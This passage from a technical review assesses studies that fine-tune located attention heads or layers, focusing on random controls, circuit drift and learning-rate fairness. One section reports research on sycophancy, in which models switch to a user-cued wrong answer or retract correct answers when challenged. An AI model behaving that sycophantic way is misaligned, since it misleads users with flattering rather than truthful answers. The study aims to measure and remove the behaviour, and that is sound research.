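Redundancy also explains much of the disagreement between gradients and ablations in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026). Ye trained small transformers, with four layers of four heads each, to reverse or sort lists of numbers. Ye ranked the 16 heads and four MLPs by the size of the gradient on their weights, which GRASS and Auto-RGN also use but attribution patching does not, and again by how much accuracy fell after mean ablation of each. The rank correlation was 0.72 for reversing and only 0.27 for sorting. Across ten sorting models that differed only in their random seed, it ranged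 from −0.18 to 0.64.

In the sorting models, heads in the second layer tended to have large gradients and small ablation effects, while heads in the last layer showed the opposite pattern. Ye concludes that gradients overstate the importance of the early heads. But when he removed the heads whose importance was supposedly overstated together, accuracy fell by 43.8 points, compared with 3.1 points per head when he removed them one at a time. He describes this as 14 times the predicted damage, but the joint effect should be compared with the sum of the separate effects. If he removed two heads at a time, as in his other tests, the drop was still about seven times that sum.

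Gradients look better than Ye allows when heads are removed in groups. On sorting, removing the high-gradient heads did more damage on average (25 points) than removing the heads that gradients had undervalued (14 points), though the results varied widely between models. Ablating one head at a time was misleading here. The correlation of 0.27 is therefore evidence that the gradient and causal rankings differ, but not that the causal ranking is the better guide to training. The models were also tiny, and Ye tested them on longer lists than they were trained on, so the figures may not carry over to large language models.

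### What controls show about head ablations

A high ablation score can mean that an attention head matters for the behaviour being studied, that it matters for the model's behaviour in general, or that the code is wrong. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) found all three possibilities worth checking in GPT-2 small.

The coding error is easy to make. An attention block computes each head's output separately, then multiplies all the outputs by one matrix, which mixes them. A researcher who zeroes "head 3's part" after this step removes a mixture of every head's output. One existing implementation made this error. On a word-copying task, its scores had a correlation of 0.06 with the correct ones, and its five most important heads included none of the correct five.

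Huang then chose the top five heads using half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. Ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws of either kind had as large an effect as the chosen five. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same in both halves (correlation 0.97), so the scores were very reliable as measurements.

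The heads were much less specific to copying. Ablating them also lowered the log-probability of correct answers to addition problems, by about 0.27. The difference between their effects on the two tasks was only weakly distinguishable from that of random heads ($p$ = 0.078), and even less so with 500 examples instead of 200 ($p$ = 0.27). Four of the five heads were in the first two layers, which many tasks rely on. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative, the chosen heads were specific to copying. This is another reason to score a second task before training the top heads. Accuracy would have been a poor metric for comparing the tasks, because GPT-2 small copied 99.5% of the words correctly and solved none of the addition problems.

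### Training changes the circuit

A perfectly accurate map can still go out of date. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, followed the circuits of Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B through ordinary fine-tuning. They measured how far a circuit had moved by adding up the changes in the causal effect $I$ of every connection between weight matrices:

$$\text{distance} = \sum_{i,j}\big|\,I_{\text{before}}(i \to j) - I_{\text{after}}(i \to j)\,\big|$$

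They then divided by the largest effect so they could compare tasks. Circuits moved even for tasks that the model already did well, and attention moved more than MLPs. For example, when the researchers trained a model to forget biological facts, the distance was 0.84 for attention and 0.57 for MLPs.

Some of that difference may be measurement error. Two noisy sets of scores will differ even if nothing has moved, and the attention scores were noisier, with a rank correlation of 0.78 between two random samples of the same data, compared with 0.96 for MLPs. Still, movement would explain another of their results. On arithmetic, training the components located before fine-tuning gave no clear advantage over training random ones, while training those located in an already fine-tuned copy did better on both arithmetic and the ability that the model was meant to keep. This method is impractical because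 it requires a full training run before the real one, but the result suggests that a map of the finished model would be useful.

### Predicting the scores after training

*Beyond Static Interpretability*, by several of the same researchers, tries to predict that map from the untrained model. It starts with a very light fine-tuning run, on 1% of the data at 1% of the usual learning rate. This changes the weights by a small amount $\Delta\theta$, which indicates the direction in which training will go. The method then measures how fast each attribution score changes as the weights move in that direction, both at the start and at a point $K$ times as far along, and averages the two rates:

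$$\text{score}_{\text{after}} \approx \text{score}_{\text{now}} + \tfrac12\big[S(\theta) + S(\theta + K\Delta\theta)\big]\cdot K\Delta\theta$$

Here $S$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the weights. Suppose a component scores 0.10 now, and its score rises by 0.002 per step of length $\Delta\theta$ at the start and by 0.001 per step at $K = 100$. The average rise is 0.0015 per step, so the predicted score is 0.10 + 0.0015 × 100 = 0.25. Nobody knows how far training will go, so the method averages the predictions for ten values of $K$. The method assumes that training continues roughly in the direction it started in, which is less likely to hold in a long training run.

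The researchers used the predicted scores to fine-tune Mistral-7B in two ways. In one, they trained the highest-scoring 20% of individual weights and froze the rest. In the other, they gave higher-scoring weight matrices larger LoRA adapters, with ranks from 1 to 32, averaging 8. The table compares the resulting accuracy with that of the same procedures using other scores.

| Scores used | Logic, top 20% of weights (%) | Arithmetic, top 20% of weights (%) | Logic, LoRA ranks (%) | Arithmetic, LoRA ranks (%) |
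|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, no selection | 69.3 | 15.7 | 99.7 | 71.8 |
| Random | 88.3 | 43.8 | 99.6 | 76.4 |
| Current model | 87.5 | 55.8 | 99.8 | 83.5 |
| After the light run | 92.8 | 87.2 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Predicted | 98.5 | 98.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Predicted scores worked better than current ones, by a wide margin on arithmetic, but most of that gain comes from scoring the model after the light run, without any prediction. The light run accounts for 16.1 of the 16.5 points gained on arithmetic with LoRA ranks, and for 31 of the 43 gained with selected weights. The prediction step mattered more on harder arithmetic, where problems had numbers of up to seven digits or took up to six steps, because scores taken after the light run were much less useful there.

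These gains may be overstated. Full fine-tuning reached only 15.7% on arithmetic, far below the score from training a random fifth of the weights, which suggests that its settings were poor. All methods used the same learning rate. The paper's figures for language understanding are also inconsistent, since it gives the same method 86.3% in one comparison and 96.3% in another. Most of the tasks have one-token answers, so the experiments do not show whether the prediction works for conversation.

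### Comparing models before and after alignment

After a model has learned from general text, developers usually train its conversational behaviour in a separate stage, called alignment training or preference tuning. Researchers can look for the layers responsible for the difference in behaviour by patching activations from the tuned model into the original one. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, did this with Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. Using 80 pairs of answers ranked by people, Chaudhury measured how much patching each layer raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

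The effect was concentrated in the middle layers. Chaudhury also fitted a regression that predicts the effect from how far apart the two models' activations are at each of the 16 layers, with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. Only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient. He concludes that alignment is located in a narrow band of middle layers, but the regression supports this only weakly. The coefficient is negative (−0.18), so a larger difference at layer 8 went with a smaller gain. This type of regression also tends to keep just one of several correlated predictors, and differences at neighbouring layers are almost certainly correlated.

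Chaudhury found that patching the tuned model's late-layer activations into the original model had little effect. This is puzzling because replacing everything in the last layer should give the original model nearly the same output as the tuned one, so late patches should carry over most of the tuned model's preference. The peak in the middle layers may therefore partly reflect how the original model's later layers respond to unfamiliar activations. Because the result comes from one pair of models, it is a poor basis for choosing which layers to train.

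In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) provide much stronger evidence about what survives alignment. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue towards a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B", and counted how often a model switched from the right answer to the cued option. They used four kinds of cue, including a false claim that the model had already given that answer. In each of three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, they replaced the outputs of eight attention heads with the outputs those heads produce without the cue. This reversed 69% to 92% of the switches, pooled over all four kinds of cue. Doing the same with random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%.

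These heads seem to exist before alignment. Gupta and colleagues copied the heads' query and output matrices from the original model into the aligned one, and the aligned model followed cues about as often as before. Original models also follow cues in plain text. In chat format, most of them rarely answer correctly in the first place, which makes them look less sycophantic than they are. Fine-tuning the original Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none with a cue, made it follow cues in chat format as often as a model fine-tuned on 939,000 examples.

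The eight heads were identified in a different model, Meta's own instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, but they still accounted for 54% to 73% of the switches in the newly tuned models. Random heads accounted for at most 3%. This is the most relevant result for a developer with an old map, because a map of one tuned version of the original model worked fairly well on others.

But later training did not change the behaviour mainly through those heads. Gupta and colleagues compared checkpoints from just before and just after a final stage of reinforcement learning, which made models more responsive to cues in almost every test. They ran each checkpoint with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers, just below the heads that attend to the cued option. In both Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, this moved the response to a suggested answer 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's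 level. Swapping the patterns in random groups of six layers moved it less than 30% of the way in the final set of controls. The weights responsible may be in even earlier layers, because attention in the six middle layers depends on the output of the layers before them. High multipliers for the layers with the strongest heads would therefore have missed much of what this training stage changed.

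Most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, and the same heads contributed only modestly to free-form answers. They did contribute when a user challenged a correct answer in a second turn. Intervening on them reversed 75% of the retractions in Gemma-2-2b and 44% in Llama-3.1-8B.

### Scoring once or repeatedly

A circuit can change in many places and still keep its most important heads, so the findings that circuits move and that heads persist conflict less than they appear to. Chen, Chen and colleagues add up changes over every connection, including weak ones, while Gupta and colleagues test whether a few strong heads still control an existing behaviour.

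For a behaviour the model already has, such as sycophancy, scoring once is probably enough to begin with, provided the model can do the task in the scoring format. A map of the original model in chat format would be nearly useless if the model rarely answers correctly in that format. For a new ability, the developer should at least train the model briefly before scoring, since that step brought most of the benefit in *Beyond Static Interpretability*.

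Rescoring during training, as in circuit-tuning, makes sense if the scores change by more than their noise. A developer can check this by scoring the same checkpoint twice with different prompts and comparing the difference between those scores with the change since the last checkpoint. If the difference and the change are about the same size, new scores will mostly add random changes to the multipliers.

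The reason to rescore is stronger when the aim is to remove a behaviour. The original heads should lose their influence as training succeeds, as head 16.39 did in pinpoint tuning, and backup heads may then take over. Rescoring could find these backups, which scores from before training would miss, as long as some of the behaviour remains to measure.

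## Whether the gain comes from the location or from training less

Fine-tuning only the parts that a causal map identifies also means training less of the model, so it may beat uniform fine-tuning even if the location contributes nothing to the gain.

### Four rival explanations

The most obvious explanation for the gain is that training fewer parameters acts as regularisation, as Zuo and colleagues suggest for their own gains. A matched random control can test this. *Beyond Static Interpretability* includes a strict one, in which the random choice keeps exactly the same distribution of ranks as the located choice. On arithmetic, training weights located in the current model gained 40 points over full fine-tuning, and training random weights gained 28. On logic problems, random weights accounted for the whole gain.

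In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen and colleagues compared training 800 circuit components of Mistral-7B with training 800 random ones. They think the improvement over unrestricted fine-tuning may have come from training fewer parameters, which makes optimisation simpler. Circuit components did better than random ones only after the researchers enlarged the circuit, perhaps because the smaller circuit had left important components frozen.

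A second possibility is that the restricted run changed the model less overall. Matching the number of trainable weights doesn't rule this out, because some weights move much further than others. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) compared Google's Gemma with MedGemma, a version specialised for medicine. Attention matrices held 16.7% of the weights studied but accounted for 35.0% of the squared change. The study therefore compared groups of matrices chosen by component type with random groups matched by number of weights, number of matrices and size of change. On average, the random groups' results came close to those of the chosen groups.

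A developer comparing two training methods can control for the size of the change by shrinking the uniform one:

$$\theta(s) = \theta^{(0)} + s\,\big(\theta_{\text{uniform}} - \theta^{(0)}\big)$$

If uniform fine-tuning moved the weights a distance of 10 and located training moved them 4, scaling the uniform change by $s = 0.4$ makes the distances equal. If the resulting model is as free of sycophancy and as good at arithmetic as the one from located training, the location contributed nothing to the gain.

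The baseline may also be badly tuned. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), ordinary LoRA averaged 55.2 on GLUE at the lowest learning rate tested and 79.7 at a rate of 0.0001. Only one variant, RaSA, clearly beat LoRA's best result, with 81.4, so the choice of learning rate mattered far more than the choice of method. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) reports that several LoRA variants peak at about the same level as ordinary LoRA when each uses a well-tuned learning rate. One of them, PiSSA, needed a lower rate than LoRA for every model and task, so comparing the two at a single shared rate would disadvantage one of them. The problem is worse when the baseline is full fine-tuning, since LoRA typically uses learning rates 10 to 100 times as high. The collapsed baseline in the English-Arabic study shows how large a false gain can get. The control is to search the same range of learning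 rates for every method, with the same number of runs.

Finally, researchers may have chosen their settings on the test set. An accuracy of 60% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points. If someone tests eight equally good models and reports the best, the score will be about 2.2 points too high on average, assuming the models' errors are independent. In practice, the models tend to get the same questions wrong, which makes the overestimate smaller. Many of the reported gains from choosing layers are about this size. Located training is particularly prone to this bias because it has an extra setting to tune. For example, Chen and colleagues used a sweep to choose the number of heads for pinpoint tuning, a setting that full fine-tuning doesn't have.

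To rule out this explanation, researchers have to make every choice on validation data and give each method the same number of tries. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026), a study of distillation (training one model to imitate another) guided by selected attention heads, corrects an unfair comparison. The researchers first tuned one training setting for the selected heads and reused it for random heads. They then tuned it separately for both, without using the test set. The selected heads kept an advantage of 0.032 in F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.044. But the researchers tested only one random set of heads, and another set might have done better or worse.

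### Located heads in vision-language models

*Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) used most of these controls in a single experiment on two models that answer questions about images, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. Each question shows two images. The first has one marked point and the second has four lettered candidates, and the model must pick the candidate that corresponds to the marked point. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. In the hardest version, semantic matching, the images show different objects of the same kind, so the model might have to match one cat's ear to another cat's ear.

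Zhang used an easier task to locate the heads, in which the same drawn shapes appear in both images. Heads scored highly if the candidates in the second image attended strongly to the matching places in the first. Zhang then blocked this attention in the top heads to decide how many to keep, and kept 32 in Qwen and 16 in InternVL. As a further causal test, Zhang changed which parts of the first image these heads attended to, without changing how much they attended to it overall. Accuracy fell by 15 to 32 points on drawn shapes and on photographs of the same scene. Doing the same to any control set of heads lowered accuracy by no more than 7 points.

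On semantic matching, however, the same interventions lowered accuracy by at most 3.6 points in Qwen and had no measurable effect in InternVL. The heads would therefore have scored low if Zhang had used the training task to locate them. Zhang chose them because they already compare images in an easier setting, and training might enable them to do so in a harder one.

The training used 2,000 semantic matching questions and rank-16 LoRA adapters on the query and key matrices of the chosen heads, about 0.02% of the model's parameters. The first kind of random control used heads from the same layers. These heads attend to the other image less than half as much as the located heads, so they might do worse just because they receive less information from it. The second kind therefore used random heads, from any layer, that attend to the other image about as much as the located heads do. Zhang chose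 learning rates on validation questions and tested on 1,000 new pairs of images.

The table gives accuracy on semantic matching and on two tasks with drawn shapes. The shape tasks were not part of the training, so changes in their accuracy are side effects.

| Parts trained | Qwen, semantic (%) | Qwen, abstract shapes (%) | Qwen, nameable shapes (%) | InternVL, semantic (%) | InternVL, abstract shapes (%) | InternVL, nameable shapes (%) |
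|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 41.4 | 68.6 | 35.4 | 52.6 | 92.6 |
| Located heads | 71.2 | 55.1 | 83.3 | 60.5 | 36.6 | 77.6 |
| Random heads, same layers | 67.7 | 45.1 | 70.1 | 58.4 | 47.4 | 90.6 |
| Heads with similar attention | 67.9 | 51.1 | 79.1 | 58.0 | 47.3 | 91.2 |
| All layers, rank 2 | 79.2 | 40.2 | 80.6 | 72.8 | 49.2 | 99.3 |

Training random heads from the same layers gave 87% of the improvement in Qwen and 92% in InternVL, so the located heads did better. Zhang repeated the comparisons training only the query matrices, because several heads in these models share the same keys, so training a key can change heads outside the chosen set. The next table shows the advantage of the located heads in percentage points, with 95% intervals that account for chance in both the test questions and the choice of control heads.

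| Model and matrices trained | Over random heads, same layers | Over heads with similar attention |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, queries and keys | 3.6 (1.4 to 6.0) | 3.3 (1.6 to 5.1) |
| Qwen, queries only | 3.5 (1.6 to 5.5) | 2.1 (0.3 to 4.0) |
| InternVL, queries and keys | 2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | 2.5 (0.8 to 4.2) |
| InternVL, queries only | 4.5 (2.1 to 7.0) | 4.3 (2.4 to 6.4) |

All eight differences are positive and no interval includes zero, so the advantage is probably real, but it is small. Zhang had decided in advance that the located heads should beat random ones by at least three points, and InternVL fell short when queries and keys were trained. Zhang also tried only three learning rates, and the highest was the best for the located heads in InternVL and in three of the four searches for the heads with similar attention. Even higher rates might have helped some of these sets more than others,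 which would change the differences between them.

The side effects were opposite in the two models. In Qwen, training the located heads improved both tasks with drawn shapes. In InternVL, it lowered accuracy by 16 points on abstract shapes and 15 on nameable ones, far more than training either kind of control head did. This is probably because the located heads were already doing the comparison in those tasks, and retraining them for semantic matching interfered with it. The InternVL result is a problem for the claim that training located components has fewer side effects, because a component that matters causally for one task may be the worst one to retrain for another. Zhang did not test the models' general abilities.

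### Why the type of control changes the verdict

Zhang's experiment can support three different conclusions, depending on the baseline. Training the located heads raised accuracy by 25 to 28 points over the original model. Accuracy was only 2 to 5 points higher than with training other heads, and it was lower than with training small adapters in every layer, by 8.0 points in Qwen and 12.3 in InternVL.

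The all-layer adapters had 1.92 million trainable weights, not many more than the 1.68 million for the located heads in Qwen, so their lead is unlikely to come from the number of weights trained. Some of the lead may come from the type of matrix, because the all-layer adapters also changed the value and output matrices. When Zhang trained the value matrices of the 32 located heads in Qwen instead of their query and key matrices, accuracy was 3.5 points higher.

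The right control depends on how much of the model the developer can train. A developer who has to train very few heads, perhaps to keep adapters tiny, needs to know whether training the located heads works better than training random ones. If every layer can be trained, the relevant comparison is with all-layer adapters, and here it favours training every layer. Studies that compare located training only with the original model include neither comparison.

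Zhang also tested whether the all-layer adapters had changed the way the located heads work. Copying only those heads' attention from the fully adapted model into the original one recovered 35% to 51% of the improvement in Qwen and 21% to 30% in InternVL, while copying random heads' attention recovered at most 7%. But most of the recovered improvement remained when Zhang computed the heads' attention with their original query and key weights, so training had mainly changed what the heads receive from earlier layers. Zhang's map included heads that matter for the improved behaviour, but it did not show which weights were best to train.

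This also makes random controls harder to interpret. Training the heads with similar attention made the located heads better at distinguishing the right candidate from the wrong ones, even though their weights stayed fixed. Training random components can therefore improve performance partly by changing the inputs to the located ones, so a small gap between training random and located components does not show that the located mechanism is unimportant.

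### Where different kinds of learning train best

If location matters, the best place to train may depend on what the model has to learn. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, tested this without using causal scores. They put LoRA adapters in all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B or in a window of eight neighbouring layers, which was early, in the middle or late. The model had to learn one of five kinds of thing:

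- a new word ("daxel" means bird)
- a new fact (the capital of Norvessa is Lumo)
- a behavioural rule (ask who the recipient is if a request for an email doesn't name one)
- a causal rule (opening Valve A lowers the temperature)
- a procedure (a device is ready only after setup, activation and verification)

They measured acquisition (accuracy on direct and reworded questions), transfer (accuracy on new uses) and boundedness (how often the model correctly refrains from applying what it has learned). The table compares the best window on each measure with training all layers.

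| What the model learns | Acquisition, best window (%) | All layers | Transfer, best window (%) | All layers | Boundedness, best window (%) | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 97.2 (early) | 99.7 | 55.0 (late) | 84.9 | 68.0 (early) | 39.7 |
| Fact | 52.1 (late) | 89.6 | 63.1 (late) | 82.0 | 57.1 (late) | 33.3 |
| Behavioural rule | 93.1 (late) | 94.0 | 90.4 (middle) | 94.2 | 85.8 (middle) | 89.6 |
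| Causal rule | 98.5 (middle) | 100.0 | 68.0 (middle) | 80.2 | 50.0 (middle) | 50.0 |
| Procedure | 75.6 (middle) | 82.7 | 62.4 (middle) | 68.7 | 82.0 (late) | 75.1 |

The best window clearly depended on the kind of learning, but no window beat training all layers on acquisition or transfer. The windows did better only on boundedness, and some of that gain may come from learning less. Before training, the model passed at least 99% of the boundedness tests for words and facts, because it had learned nothing that it could apply in the wrong place. Learning less can't be the whole explanation, since the early window learned even fewer facts than the late one (32.4%) and was also less bounded (37.6%).

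Of the five, the behavioural rule is the closest to the sycophancy case, in which a model should revise an answer only if it was wrong. Training late layers taught the model the action, but the model also acted in more than a third of the cases where it shouldn't have. Training middle layers gave 85.8% restraint, compared with 64.2% for late layers, but acquisition was about five points lower.

All-layer adapters had four times as many trainable weights as a window, so Ramnauth and Scassellati repeated the comparison at equal capacity, either by raising the rank in each window from 8 to 32 or by lowering the all-layer rank from 8 to 2. Most differences between windows persisted. For example, late layers were still the best window for facts, and middle layers still gave the best restraint for the behavioural rule. Training all layers still gave the best transfer in eight of the ten comparisons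 and tied in one, so its advantage doesn't come only from having more weights.

For new words, training early layers had given much better boundedness than training all layers, but this advantage disappeared in the experiment where the all-layer adapters had rank 2. The early window scored 46.4% and all layers 51.1%. However, the early window's own score had dropped from 68.0% to 46.4%, even though it had rank 8 in both experiments and apparently the same set-up. Ramnauth and Scassellati used three runs per condition, which is too few when results vary this much between experiments.

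They also tested the main predictions in four other models. In all five models, late layers transferred new facts better than early ones, and middle layers gave better restraint than late ones for the behavioural rule. The advantage of early layers for learning words did not hold in Qwen2.5-14B, where late layers did 48 points better. The choice of model accounted for 34% of the variation in these profiles and the kind of learning for 25%, so a developer can't choose a depth from the kind of learning alone. The experiment is good evidence that location affects what a model learns, but it does not show that causal tracing would find the right location.

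### Testing every possible choice of layers

Even a study with random controls may use too few of them. Pasichnyk (2026) discovered this when correcting an earlier version of *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule*. The model was ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and it got 453 of 10,000 test images wrong. Pasichnyk measured gradient size in each of seven groups of layers on misclassified images, then retrained only the three groups with the largest gradients for 30 epochs. This fixed seven more errors than it introduced. In the earlier version, Pasichnyk had concluded that gradients on errors show which layers to repair.

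There are only 35 ways to choose three groups out of seven, so Pasichnyk tried all of them with the same procedure. The set chosen by gradients ranked 11th. The best set fixed a net 18 errors and the worst added 20. If the gradients carried no information, the chosen set would do this well or better 31% of the time.

A few random picks can easily hide a result like this. Of the other 34 sets, 24 did worse than the chosen one, so it would beat a single random set 71% of the time and three random sets 34% of the time. Comparing it with the average of several random sets would also mislead, since the average over all 35 was a net gain of only about two errors. In general, if location makes no difference, the chance that a located set beats all of $n$ random sets is

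$$\frac{1}{n+1}$$

With three random sets, that is 25%. It takes 19 to bring it down to 5%.

Zhang used few controls by this standard, only three sets of heads with similar attention for each model. The located heads beat all three sets in both models, which would happen by chance one time in 16. The actual scores make chance even less likely. In Qwen, the control sets scored between 67.4% and 68.3%, and the located heads scored 71.2%.

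The gradients in Pasichnyk's experiment were somewhat useful. Sets that included the group with the largest gradient fixed a net 6.2 errors on average, while the others added a net 1.4. The worst sets consisted mostly of groups with small gradients, and Pasichnyk concludes that the ranking is better for deciding which layers to leave alone than which to train. That conclusion needs care, because a group ranked sixth of seven was in all three of the best sets.

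The exact ranks are also uncertain, because the best and worst sets differ by less than 0.4 percentage points of accuracy. Repeating the run with the chosen set changed its result by only one error, but a different set went from a net gain of 22 errors in an earlier experiment to 9 in this one. Pasichnyk also used test images to choose the layers, which should have favoured the method, so its mediocre rank counts more strongly against it.

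The ranking itself is weak evidence about language models, because Pasichnyk used gradients instead of causal scores and repaired a small image classifier that had few errors left to fix. The lesson about controls still applies, and it matters more for language models because nobody can test every choice. There are about 3.1 million ways to choose 8 of 28 layers and roughly $10^{115}$ ways to choose 64 of 1,600 heads. A developer could still train 20 or more random sets, in short runs or in a smaller model, and report how the located set ranks among them.

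### Which studies used which controls

The table lists the controls in the main studies. None of these studies appears to have matched the total size of the change, so the table has no column for it.

| Study | Parts trained | Random parts trained the same way | All layers, similar number of trainable weights | Tuning and testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, pinpoint tuning | Heads, by path patching | Yes | No | Number of heads set by a sweep |
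| Mytsyk and colleagues | Heads, by patching | No, only silenced | No | One run per method |
| Zuo and colleagues | Layers, by ablation | Yes | Yes | One learning rate in the main comparison |
| *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* | Blocks of layers, by patching and validation | No | No | Five learning rates per block |
| Chen and colleagues, *Navigating by Old Maps* | Circuit components | Yes | No | 800 components in each set |
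| *Beyond Static Interpretability* | Weights and LoRA ranks, by predicted scores | Yes | Unclear | One learning rate for all methods |
| Guo and colleagues | MLPs, by probes or path patching | Yes | No | Sets of equal size |
| Wang and Veitch | Heads, by probes | Yes | No | 16 random sets, then 24 single heads |
| Zhang | Heads, by attention and blocking | Yes, of two kinds | Yes | Learning rates chosen on validation data, new test images |
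| Ramnauth and Scassellati | Windows of layers, without scores | Other windows | Yes | Three runs per condition |
| Pasichnyk | Groups of layers, by gradients | All 35 sets | No | Layers chosen using test images |
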